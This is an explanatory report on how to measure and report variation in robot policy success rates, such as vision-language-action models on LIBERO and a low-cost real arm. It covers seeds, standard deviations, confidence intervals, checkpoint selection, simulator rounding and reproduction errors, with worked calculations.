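# Reporting means, standard deviations, confidence intervals and ranges over repeated runs of robot policies

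## What a run is, and why one success rate is not enough

A policy is any rule that chooses a robot's actions. One kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Researchers judge policies mainly by their task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Many papers report this rate as a single figure, as if it were a fixed property of the policy, like its number of parameters.

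But *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of four kinds of policy on a low-cost robot arm, found that the success rate varies even when researchers test the same checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights) again. Retraining the policy can also change the rate. Researchers usually describe this variation with the mean, the standard deviation, the confidence interval and the range. These are easy to calculate, but it is harder to know exactly what the researchers repeated, so it helps to follow one test from the beginning.

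### One LIBERO evaluation, step by step

Many VLA papers report results on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study how robots can learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. VLA researchers mostly use four groups of ten tasks, known as suites. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, and it must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its position. LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout and varies the goal. LIBERO-Long, or LIBERO-10, has longer tasks with several steps. Each task has a list of conditions, such as a certain object being in the basket, and the simulator ends the attempt as a success once all of them hold.

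*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced OpenVLA, an openly released VLA model with seven billion parameters. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tested a version of it on LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten tasks. Each task has 50 fixed starting scenes, which specify the objects and their positions. In each episode, which other papers call a rollout or a trial, the simulator loads a scene and waits ten time steps for the objects to settle. The model then controls the robot for at most 520 steps, and the episode ends in success or failure. A run is one complete pass through all the tasks and scenes, which here makes 500 episodes. The model succeeded in 258 of them, a success rate of 51.6%. Rates for single tasks ranged from 12% (putting two moka pots on the stove) to 80% (putting a book into a caddy). A run over all four LIBERO suites has 2,000 episodes.

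The original OpenVLA paper reports 53.7% for the same suite, based on 500 episodes under each of three random seeds, 1,500 in all. Readers can't tell from the two percentages alone whether the 2.1-point gap has a cause, such as different weights. If the episodes were independent, chance alone could easily produce a gap this large (own calculation).

A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. The training seed fixes the randomness in training, so changing it produces a new checkpoint. The evaluation seed fixes the randomness in testing and does not affect the weights. *SOAR* (2026) trained a baseline, the VLA model π0.5, with three training seeds and reports 96.50 ± 0.35% on LIBERO. *PINT* (2026) tested one checkpoint of a different model with three evaluation seeds and reports 98.00 ± 0.20%. The first ± includes variation from both retraining and testing, while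 the second includes only variation from testing, even though the two entries look alike in a table.

*OpenVLA* does not state which kind of seed it varied. It reports its results with a standard error, which is the uncertainty of a mean. For the fine-tuned OpenVLA, these errors match what 1,500 independent episodes alone would produce (own calculation), which suggests that the ± does not include differences between seeds. Evaluation seeds also differ in what they control. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) runs each checkpoint with the seeds 1, 7 and 42 on a fixed set of scenes, whereas in one of the tests in *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) the evaluation seeds determine the scenes.

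Papers also differ in how much they test. *Harness VLA* (2026) uses ten episodes per LIBERO task, 400 in total, while most others use 50 per task. *PriorVLA* (2026) uses the full 50 but only one evaluation seed. *RageVLA* (2026) uses one training seed and 12,000 episodes of LIBERO-PRO, a variant that changes one thing at a time, such as an object or its position. That many episodes give a very precise estimate of the checkpoint's success rate, but they cannot show whether a second training run would have produced an equally good checkpoint.

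### What nine successes in ten can mean

Suppose a policy completes 9 of 10 episodes, so its measured success rate is 90%. A researcher wants to know the probability that the policy succeeds in another episode of the same kind. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so the researcher uses the 90% as an estimate of it.

To see how rough an estimate it is, take a policy whose true probability of success is 70%, and assume that the episodes are independent. The chance of nine successes followed by one failure is 0.7⁹ × 0.3, or about 1.2%. The failure can fall in any of ten places, so the chance of exactly nine successes is about 12%. The same calculation works for other policies (all values are own calculations):

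| True probability of success | Chance of exactly 9 successes in 10 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 32% |
| 99% | 9% |

A policy that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time could both plausibly get nine successes in ten trials. The same policy can also get different results from run to run. A policy with a true success probability of 90% gets exactly nine successes in only 39% of ten-trial runs, all ten in 35%, and eight or fewer in 26%.

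Ten episodes per task is a realistic number. *OpenVLA* tested each policy with ten episodes on each of 17 tasks on one real robot, and with five episodes on each of 12 tasks on another. The 170 pooled episodes from the first robot are much better evidence than any ten of them, but the pooled success rate estimates something different, an average over tasks that may differ as widely as the moka pots and the book. It holds only for that mixture of tasks and scenes.

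### Mean, standard deviation, confidence interval and range

The three runs in *PINT* gave 98.2%, 97.8% and 98.0%, and they are enough to illustrate all four statistics.

The mean is the sum of the results divided by the number of runs, here 98.0%, and it shows how well the checkpoint does on average. The sample standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of a single run from the mean, here 0.20 percentage points. Readers need it to judge how much results may differ from one run to the next. A confidence interval shows how precisely the runs have located the true mean. It comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For these three runs, the 95% interval is about 97.5% to 98.5% (own calculation). The observed range is the lowest and highest results among the runs, here 97.8% to 98.2%.

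The confidence interval is wider than the range in this case because, with only three runs, the true mean may well lie outside the observed results.

The SD and the confidence interval are easy to mix up, since either can follow a ± sign. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) points out that they measure different things and that a paper may report both. As runs are added, the SD settles near some value, while the confidence interval keeps narrowing. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports both for its own model on LIBERO, with an SD across three training seeds and separate confidence intervals for the uncertainty from the limited number of episodes. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the mean, SD, minimum and maximum, after finding widely different results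 under identical test conditions.

All of this also applies to the attack success rate (ASR), the share of episodes in which an attack or hazard test produces the intended failure.

### What papers have reported

Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, reviewed 13 real-robot VLA papers from 2023 to 2025, including those on RT-2, OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1. They usually reported 10 to 20 episodes per condition, meaning one policy on one task. None gave confidence intervals or used a paired test, which compares two policies scene by scene on the same scenes. Arkhangelskiy lists one recent exception, a study of large behavior models by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, with 50 real and 200 simulated episodes per condition and a full statistical analysis.

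The survey is one author's table, and several of its counts are approximate. Its entry for OpenVLA, "No CIs", is correct but a little harsh, because that paper reports standard errors with its averages, and readers can use them to calculate rough intervals. The survey's overall finding is still hard to dispute. In a neighbouring field, papers often omit even the number of attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) found that number in only 70 of 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands, though it may have missed a few.

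Newer VLA papers are mixed. *ALAM* (2026) states that it has no confidence intervals, SDs across seeds or significance tests for its main results. *Alignment-Guided Flow Transformer for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Learning* (2026) averages three evaluation runs but leaves error bars out of its main tables, for clarity and for comparability with earlier papers that give only means. Comparability is a weak reason, because the three results were already available and adding a ± to the paper's own mean would not have made it harder to compare with the earlier ones.

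In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain that papers often report a success rate with little or no information about the number of attempts, the starting conditions, or what counted as success. Each of these can change the conclusion. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down, two judged the run a failure and one a success. Two of their shirt-folding policies scored 72% and 80%, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting conditions and mostly failed from a fourth. If the policies had been tested on different mixes of these conditions, one could have looked far better than the other.

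To show why the number of attempts matters, they use a pancake task in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming that all success probabilities are equally likely before the trials, they calculate an 11% probability that the second policy is better, despite the large gap in success rates. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, that probability would be close to zero. A reader who has only the percentages cannot tell these two cases apart.

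They therefore recommend that researchers write down the success criteria beforehand, match the scenes between policies, and alternate the policies within one session while the evaluator does not know which one is running. They also recommend reporting counts along with percentages, a statistical analysis, and a description of the failures. Describing the failures can reveal differences between policies that no interval can show. Two policies for placing an energy bar on a tray succeeded 13 and 14 times out of 20, but the first policy's failures were mostly in grasping or holding the bar, while the second picked it up every time and sometimes put it in the wrong place. *Mulligan* (2026), a recent real-robot paper, follows much of this advice by matching scenes, setting criteria in advance and reporting intervals.

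### The precedent in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, had this argument some years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot with identical settings, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although the groups differed only in their seeds. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers that Henderson and colleagues had reviewed, their own included, used five seeds or fewer. *Let's Play Again* (2019) added that the performance of a single trained agent also varies from test to test.

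In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see how much a published figure based on only a few runs could have varied. For at least one pair of algorithms, the published ranking may be wrong. Reliable medians would have required roughly 50 to 100 runs, more than most projects can pay for, so they advised researchers to report intervals for the few runs they have. They also note that a run is not the same as a seed, because computations on graphics processors can differ even with the same seed.

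Robot researchers mainly took the interval from this. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, cites both Agarwal and colleagues and Kress-Gazit and colleagues for it. The paper adds that when each job in a run starts from the state the previous job left behind, the jobs are not independent, so the analysis has to treat the whole run as the unit or otherwise allow for the dependence. However, a "run" in reinforcement learning normally includes a new training, while in VLA work it is often just another test of the same checkpoint. An interval over such tests leaves out the variation between trainings.

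### When a single number is defensible

Episodes on a real robot take up the robot and a person's time, and equipment breaks. *SOLE-R1* (2026) makes the usual compromise, with three training seeds and typically 20 episodes per evaluation in simulation, but one seed and 10 episodes on the real robot. It would be unreasonable to demand the same statistics from both. Careful planning can make a small number of episodes more informative. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot-control agents built on GPT-6, calls one episode per task cheap but unreliable, and repeated only the tasks with the least reliable scores. Its 111 episodes gave a steadier overall score than 126 episodes spread evenly over all 42 tasks.

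A very large effect also shows up in few episodes. After reorganizing their lab, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 episodes from the same starting conditions, and it failed in all 8 new ones. If its true success probability had still been 65%, eight failures would occur in about one in 4,400 such tests (own calculation), so it is clear even without a confidence interval that something in the lab had changed. In Arkhangelskiy's robot experiment, five episodes per policy and object were likewise enough for a simple success-rate test to distinguish the weakest of four policies from the others.

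Many differences that VLA papers report are much smaller than that. The new method in *SOAR* beats its strongest baseline by 0.71 percentage points on LIBERO, and both have an SD of about 0.35 points across training seeds. From one run of each, a reader could not tell whether the method or the seed made the difference.

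## Why the same robot policy scores differently from run to run

Two tests of what a paper calls the same policy can differ in more than the training seed. The researchers may have picked a different checkpoint or drawn different scenes. The policy may have sampled different random actions, and the simulator may have rounded its numbers differently. On a real robot, the lighting, the objects and the person who resets them change too. To measure the effect of any one of these, researchers have to repeat the step that introduces it and keep the rest as constant as they can.

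### Training and the choice of checkpoint

Training uses random numbers to set the starting values of any weights that are not pretrained, to order the examples, and, in some training methods, to add noise. To measure their effect, researchers train the policy again with new seeds and test each resulting checkpoint in the same way. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) trained each of two models three times and kept the evaluation tasks and seeds fixed. On LIBERO, the models scored 98.13 ± 0.13% and 96.75 ± 0.15% (mean ± sample SD). On LIBERO-Plus, which changes LIBERO's scenes and instructions, they scored 64.61 ± 0.37% and 79.92 ± 0.43%.

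These spreads are very small. If each LIBERO run had the usual 2,000 episodes, and the episodes were independent, chance alone would produce SDs of 0.3 to 0.4 points (own calculation). Using the same scenes in every run probably reduces the spread, since a scene that is easy for one checkpoint tends to be easy for the next. Three runs can also have similar scores by chance. Other policies' scores depend much more on the seed, as the robot-arm study below found.

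A single training run also produces many checkpoints, and the score depends on which one the researchers test. They can see this variation only by testing several checkpoints from the same run. For *PLaW-VLA* (2026), success on LIBERO was 78.22% after 10,000 training updates, 94.30% after 20,000 and 97.40% after 30,000. It then stayed between 96.47% and 97.40% until 50,000 updates, so the choice of stopping point in that range hardly mattered. For one of the models in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, however, success on a simulated kitchen task fell from 76% after 35 passes through the training data to 40% after 50 passes.

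Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can also bias the result upward. According to *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the prevailing practice is to deploy the checkpoint with the highest success rate in tests, but that score is likely to be partly luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true success probability of 50% and each is tested in 20 episodes, the best score will be 67% on average (own calculation). *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for handling cables, picked checkpoints using the evaluation episodes themselves and describes the resulting figures as optimistic.

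The solution is to test the chosen checkpoint again on scenes that weren't used to choose it. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) divided the simulated episodes into two groups, used one to choose a checkpoint, and only then ran the other. Choosing by prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training would take less effort, but it does not seem to work well. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared such errors with results from 930 episodes on a real arm. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, lower error was not associated with a higher success rate.

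### Scenes and random actions

Many benchmarks use a fixed list of starting scenes. Repeating the test on the same list cannot show whether those scenes happened to be easy, so researchers have to draw new ones. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) drew a new list for LIBERO with the benchmark's own scene generator and ran 10,000 episodes per policy. The success rates of three policies changed by −0.62, +0.30 and −0.14 percentage points, no more than the noise between reruns.

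However, the generator can be too narrow. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the robot receives five instructions in a row, and its score is the average number it completes. The blocks on the table start in varying positions during training, but always in the same positions in the official test. When Jiang and colleagues drew the test positions from the training range instead, the score of a policy called X-VLA fell from 4.17 to 3.14, and the scores of two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50. New task sequences from the official generator had changed the three policies' scores by at most 0.11, so repeating the official test with new sequences would not have revealed the problem.

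Some policies also behave randomly when the scene is the same. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start with random numbers and turn them into a movement step by step, so one camera image can lead to different movements. To isolate this effect, researchers keep the checkpoint and scenes the same and change only the random numbers. The study of geometric models did this with the VLA model GR00T and found that results varied widely between repetitions. It fixed the random numbers for its main comparisons, which makes the results repeatable, but the policy would still behave randomly in normal use.

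### The simulator

Even with every seed fixed, a simulator may not give the same result twice. Jia ran one policy twice on the same 24 simulated episodes with identical settings, and it succeeded in 15 episodes the first time and 14 the second. Jia attributes the difference to rounding on the graphics processor (GPU).

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives the same result, so the sum is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU does many additions in parallel, and their order can vary from run to run.

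*GPUSimBench* (2026) studied simulators that run large batches of robots at once on a GPU. Results varied between runs even with seeds fixed and task randomization switched off. The paper attributes this to tiny rounding differences, which can change the order in which the simulator handles contacts or the point at which it stops refining a solution. In a long task with many contacts, these differences build up until the robots are in visibly different states.

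Different hardware can also add to the variation between runs. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) tested the same checkpoints with two evaluation seeds on each of two GPU models. On LIBERO the results varied by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points, but on RoboCasa-GR1, a set of 24 simulated environments, a checkpoint's score could shift by several points when only the GPU changed. The SD over the four runs combines the effects of seed and hardware, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. *RoboDojo* (2026) found more stable results in its own simulator, using three policies and three seeds on each of three GPUs. But the GPUs were all the same model, so this gives little evidence of how much scores would change on a different one.

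### Light, wear and people

Nobody can restore a real robot's scene exactly between runs. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets researchers test their models remotely on ten robots. It reports that a measured success rate can go from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same objects, task and model.

Yakefu and colleagues found that scores varied partly because of the person placing the objects. In an experiment with two tasks, they compared testers who had collected the training demonstrations, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and testers who were trying to get a high score. The last group got higher scores; they watched where the robot succeeded and moved later placements towards those spots, in a way that looked random. The newcomers' scores were the least stable because they did not know how far the objects were supposed to move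 and sometimes hit a good or bad spot by accident. Yakefu and colleagues now have testers move the objects until they match a reference photo overlaid on the live camera image. In their experience, this gives more stable results than even the experienced testers did. Measuring how much the tester affects scores requires having different people reset the scenes for the same checkpoint.

Yakefu and colleagues do not try to control slow changes in lighting and camera position, arguing that VLA models should cope with them. In support, they show that altering a camera image leaves the models' planned movements largely the same. This evidence is weak because it comes from one image and does not measure success. The robot-arm study *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* measured success in different light. Five checkpoints of one policy got the arm moving in 2 of 50 episodes in dim light and 16 of 50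 in bright light, and their successes rose from 2 to 8. That policy was not a VLA model. A small VLA model in the same study did slightly worse in bright light, but the difference could be due to chance.

The effect of wear is harder to isolate. The operator of that arm regularly replaced the felt balls it had to pick up, and RoboChallenge pauses a test when a robot breaks and resumes it after the repair. The results of a test repeated weeks later would reflect wear, but also any change in the light or the cameras.

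Scores can also vary because someone has to decide whether each episode was a success. Having a second person score the same recordings shows how much the results depend on the scorer, without any new robot time.

### 1,340 episodes on one low-cost arm

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* repeated both the training and the testing on a real robot. The robot, an SO-101 arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts, had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball lying with two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study compared ACT and Diffusion Policy, which learn from scratch, with the pretrained VLA models SmolVLA and π0.5. It trained the models on 12 to 200 human demonstrations, mostly with two to four separately trained checkpoints for each amount.

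In a normal block of tests, one checkpoint attempted the task once from each of ten fixed ball placements. One operator scored 1,340 episodes in 126 blocks over 17 days. Some policies depended heavily on the amount of training data. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 episodes when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100.

The operator tested nine checkpoints twice and one three times, which gives twelve pairs of blocks. The last column of the table below is this report's own calculation of how much the two results in each pair would differ on average if every episode were an independent coin toss with the pair's average success rate. For example, results of 4 and 8 give a rate of 60%, and two sets of ten tosses at that rate differ by 1.7 successes on average.

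| Checkpoint | Successes in 10 | Difference | Average difference from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 12 demonstrations | 4, 5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| π0.5, 25 demonstrations | 4, 8 | 4 | 1.7 |
| π0.5, 50 demonstrations | 9, 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| π0.5, 100 demonstrations | 6, 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| π0.5, 200 demonstrations | 8, 7 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Diffusion Policy, 50 demonstrations, seed 1 | 4, 7, 8 | 3, 1 and 4 | 1.8, 1.5 and 1.7 |
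| Diffusion Policy, 50 demonstrations, seed 3 | 3, 3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Diffusion Policy, 100 demonstrations, seed 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion Policy, 200 demonstrations, seed 3 | 7, 2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Diffusion Policy, 100 untrimmed demonstrations, seed 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the twelve pairs | | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Repeat tests of the same checkpoint differed by 2 successes in 10 on average, and chance alone would have produced a difference of 1.4. The rest of the difference may also be due to chance, which would produce a spread this large across all the repeat tests about 7% of the time (own calculation).

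If chance alone had decided each episode, about 44 of the 120 placements would have had a different outcome the second time, and 40 did. The second attempt from the same placement succeeded in 39 of 56 cases after a success and in 23 of 44 after a failure, so the placement mattered a little. Single outcomes varied slightly less than chance predicts, but the totals varied somewhat more, so something such as the light may have shifted whole blocks up or down. The drop from 7 to 2 came after six days, but ten checkpoints are too few to establish such an effect. Two blocks of ten have to differ by about six successes before a researcher can rule out chance with any confidence.

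This measurement noise makes it hard to see the effect of the training seed. To separate the two, the study divided the spread between blocks by the spread that independent coin tosses would produce. A ratio of 1 means chance alone could explain the spread.

| Policy | Ratio between separately trained checkpoints | Ratio between repeat tests of one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1.4 | not repeated |
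| π0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| SmolVLA | 1.6 | not repeated |
| Diffusion Policy | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Scores varied no more between separately trained π0.5 checkpoints than they did when the operator retested a single checkpoint, so the study found no sign that the training seed affected π0.5's scores. One ACT seed scored worse than the others for most dataset sizes, but the author noticed this only after seeing the results and does not claim that the effect is real.

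Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable. With 100 demonstrations, the first seed scored 6 of 10 and the second scored 0 of 10 twice. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed scored 3 of 10, while the second scored 7 and then 2 in a repeat test of the same checkpoint. Differences between seeds therefore can't explain all of the spread.

The clearest seed effect was in SmolVLA, where the seed mostly affected whether the arm started moving, not how well it handled the ball. With 200 demonstrations, checkpoints from the four seeds started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten episodes. Many of the other episodes ended with the arm still in its resting position. In the demonstrations, the operator typically waited almost three seconds before moving, and the author suspects that some checkpoints learned to copy this. When the arm did start, success rates were similar across the seeds. Cowling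 later found that these checkpoints' errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%, so only running the robot could have revealed the problem.

With ten episodes per checkpoint, the study could detect only very large seed effects, such as 3 successes with one seed and 9 with another. Smaller effects may well exist for ACT and π0.5.

The operator knew which policy was running, so the study also compared the scores with the joint and camera recordings. For every episode, it checked whether the arm had moved, whether the ball had been between the gripper's jaws, and whether the ball was still on the table at the end. The recordings contradicted the score sheet in 27 episodes, or 2.0%. Correcting these changed sixteen successes to failures, six failures to successes, and the category of five failures, so total successes fell from 473 to 463. Some errors were slips, such as results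 entered one row too low. In six of the supposed successes, the ball was still in the gripper when time ran out, and in four the arm had never moved.

Ten successes out of 1,340 episodes make little difference overall, but one or two can noticeably change a result based on ten episodes. The corrections mostly went in one direction, which may be a coincidence but is a good reason to score without knowing which policy is running. An audit of this kind can correct only errors visible in the recordings, and it cannot settle whether the definition of success was sensible.

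### What repetition cannot reveal

Repeating a test reveals random error, which raises some results and lowers others, so it averages out over many runs. Systematic error shifts all the results in the same direction. If a policy's true success rate is 90% and a wrong setting lowers it by 30 points, ten runs will all come out near 60%. The SD will be small and the confidence interval narrow, and further runs will narrow the interval but leave it near 60%.

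Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, came across several such settings while building software that tests different VLA models on different benchmarks. To check it, they tried to reproduce the published scores of six models. Early attempts sometimes failed badly because of one undocumented detail:

| Setting | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong source for the robot's own position, X-VLA on LIBERO | 97.8% to 42% |
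| Different convention for converting rotations, OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long | 95% to 56% |
| The same mismatch on LIBERO-Goal | 97% to 83% |
| Missing position input, GR00T on SimplerEnv | 30–55% to 0% |
| Leaving out an image crop, OpenVLA | about 3 points lower |

Statistics would not have revealed any of these errors. With 2,000 episodes, a measured success rate of 42% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 44% (own calculation), which is still more than 50 points from the correct rate. Choi and colleagues found the errors by comparing intermediate values in their software with those in the original code.

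The missing image crop is perhaps the most worrying case, because a loss of 3 points looks like an ordinary result, while a score of 0% would make anyone look for a bug. Many papers claim improvements smaller than 3 points. If researchers make such a mistake with the older model they are comparing against, their own model will look better than it is, however many times they repeat the test.

After the corrections, most scores were close to the published ones. On LIBERO, five of the six models were within 0.8 points, and GR00T, for which Choi and colleagues used a community checkpoint, was 2.1 points lower. On SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot setups, the gaps reached 8 points. Some of this may be chance, because one pass through the four standard tasks for one of the robots has only 96 episodes. A remaining difference in settings may also have contributed to GR00T's gap, which was the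 largest.

An automatic scoring rule can be systematically wrong too. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. *SPECOLA* (2026) found one episode that passed the simulator's test by 0.056 mm and another that failed by 14.9 mm, although the final positions differed by less than the width of the pudding. The simulator applies the same cutoff every time, so repeated runs won't show how much the success rate depends on that cutoff.

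On a real robot, a systematic error can also appear between sessions. The shirt-folding policy failed all eight trials after Kress-Gazit and colleagues reorganized their lab, including four from starting conditions in which it had previously succeeded ten times out of ten. Because the new results were all the same, their spread would not have revealed the change. The researchers noticed it because they had kept the old starting conditions and used them again.

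*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* used a similar check. Diffusion Policy had almost never started moving until the author trimmed the idle seconds from the beginning of the demonstrations. The tests before and after the trim were on different days, so a change in the setup could have caused the improvement. The author therefore trained another checkpoint on the untrimmed demonstrations and tested it alongside the checkpoints trained on the trimmed ones. It failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes, so a change in the setup is an unlikely explanation.

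A stronger check is to rebuild the whole setup somewhere else. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, designed a benchmark for this purpose, with an SO-101 arm, two cameras and a light box for about $1,050. Someone new to the benchmark followed the instructions to assemble a second copy at another location. Huang and colleagues then tested four policies there with the same starting scenes, on five tasks like those in training and three with changes such as new colours. Each policy had five episodes per task.

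| Policy | Familiar tasks, original | Familiar tasks, second site | Changed tasks, original | Changed tasks, second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 28% | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| SmolVLA | 40% | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| π0 | 56% | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| π0.5 | 72% | 68% | 73% | 67% |

No policy's result changed by more than two successes on either set of tasks, and the order of the four stayed the same. This is encouraging, but the number of episodes is small. Overall, the policies succeeded in 82 of 160 episodes at the original site and 78 of 160 at the second. If the episodes were independent, the true average success rate could be anywhere from about 13 percentage points lower at the second site to 8 points higher (own calculation). Huang and colleagues also picked the tasks with the highest original scores, which makes a small drop likely even if the two setups are equally good, just as the best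 of ten checkpoints tends to score lower on a new test.

The second site could reveal errors in how people build the setup, such as a badly placed camera, but not a mistake that both sites shared, such as one in the software that runs the policies. Finding a shared mistake takes an independent implementation, like the one by Choi and colleagues.

### What each kind of repetition measures

In practice, a repeated test usually picks up several sources of variation at once, and the spread describes all of them together.

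| Held fixed | Repeated | What the spread describes |
|---|---|---|
| Data, training recipe, scenes and evaluation seeds | Training, with new seeds | Differences between trained checkpoints, plus any chance variation in testing them |
| One training run and the scenes | Testing, with checkpoints from different stages | How much the score depends on when training stops, plus chance in testing |
| Checkpoint and scene generator | Testing, with newly drawn scenes | Luck in the choice of scenes, plus the policy's random actions |
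| Checkpoint, scenes and hardware | Testing, with new random numbers for the actions | The policy's random actions, plus any rounding effects |
| Checkpoint, scenes, hardware and all seeds | Testing, with nothing changed | Rounding and timing effects in the simulator and the policy's software |
| Checkpoint, scenes and all seeds | Testing, on different GPU models | The same effects, plus differences between GPU models |
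| Checkpoint, placements and session on a real robot | A block of episodes | Random actions, imperfect resets and small physical differences |
| Checkpoint and placements on a real robot | A block of episodes, on different days | All of that, plus changes in light, cameras and wear |
| Recorded episodes | Scoring, by different people | Disagreement about what counts as success |
| Checkpoint, tasks and written protocol | The whole setup, rebuilt by someone else | Differences between the setups, plus chance in testing, but no error that they share |

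## Means and sample standard deviations over runs

Whatever researchers repeat, they end up with a short list of success rates, one per run, which they summarize with a mean and an SD. Papers calculate the SD in more than one way, and three runs provide surprisingly little information about it.

### Three training runs, worked through

In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 pretrained image encoders, the networks that turn camera images into numbers a policy can use. They trained the same kind of policy on top of each encoder and tested it on 12 simulated kitchen tasks. For four encoders, they repeated the training with three seeds. With one of these, DINOv2, the three policies scored 28.22%, 32.28% and 29.11%.

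For n runs with results x₁ to xₙ, the formulas are as follows (the SD and standard error in the last column are own calculations):

| Quantity | Formula | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 29.87% |
| Sample SD | s = √( ((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²) / (n − 1) ) | 2.13 points |
| Standard error of the mean | s / √n | 1.23 points |

The three runs lie 1.65 points below the mean, 2.41 above it and 0.76 below it. The squares of these distances are 2.72, 5.81 and 0.58, which add up to 9.11. Dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives 2.13.

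Liang and colleagues publish an SD of 1.74, which they correctly label a population SD. They divide 9.11 by 3, the number of runs, before taking the square root. That formula suits a complete set of results, such as the marks of everyone in a class. Three training runs are a sample from the many that other seeds would have produced, and for a sample, dividing by n gives an SD that is too small on average.

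The sample formula divides by n − 1 because nobody knows the true mean, μ, so the formula measures distances from the mean of the runs, x̄. The sum of squared distances is smallest when measured from x̄, and the sum from μ is larger by n(x̄ − μ)². If σ is the true SD, the sum from μ averages nσ² over many repetitions, and n(x̄ − μ)² averages σ², because the variance (the squared SD) of a mean of n independent runs is σ²/n. That leaves an average of (n − 1)σ² for the sum from x̄, so dividing that sum by n − 1 gives σ² on average. With a single run, the population formula gives an SD of zero, while the sample formula gives 0/0, which is sensible because one run contains no information about spread.

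Multiplying a population SD over n runs by √(n/(n − 1)) gives the sample SD. The factor is 1.41 for two runs, 1.22 for three and 1.05 for ten, so the choice of formula matters most when there are few runs.

Liang and colleagues used one training seed per encoder when they compared all 20 encoders. The DINOv2 run in that comparison scored 32.28%, which put DINOv2 third, ahead of the newer DINOv3, which scored 31.22%. The mean of the three DINOv2 runs, including this one, was 29.87%, which would have put it behind DINOv3. Liang and colleagues advise readers to look at the single score and the mean together.

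### What can follow the ± sign

A ± sign has no fixed meaning, so readers need to know which quantity comes after it. The same three DINOv2 runs give four different results (all but the population SD are own calculations):

| Quantity after ± | DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| Standard error | 29.87 ± 1.23 |
| Population SD | 29.87 ± 1.74 |
| Sample SD | 29.87 ± 2.13 |
| Half the width of a 95% confidence interval | 29.87 ± 5.30 |

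Papers report different measures of spread over repeated runs. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* gives population standard deviations (SDs) over three tests of one checkpoint and states that they are descriptive, not confidence intervals. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* gives sample SDs over three training seeds. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) gives standard errors over five runs, each including both training and testing. One of its encoders scored 65.0 ± 0.4%. Multiplying this standard error by √5 gives an SD of about 0.9 points (own calculation), which estimates how much single training runs vary.

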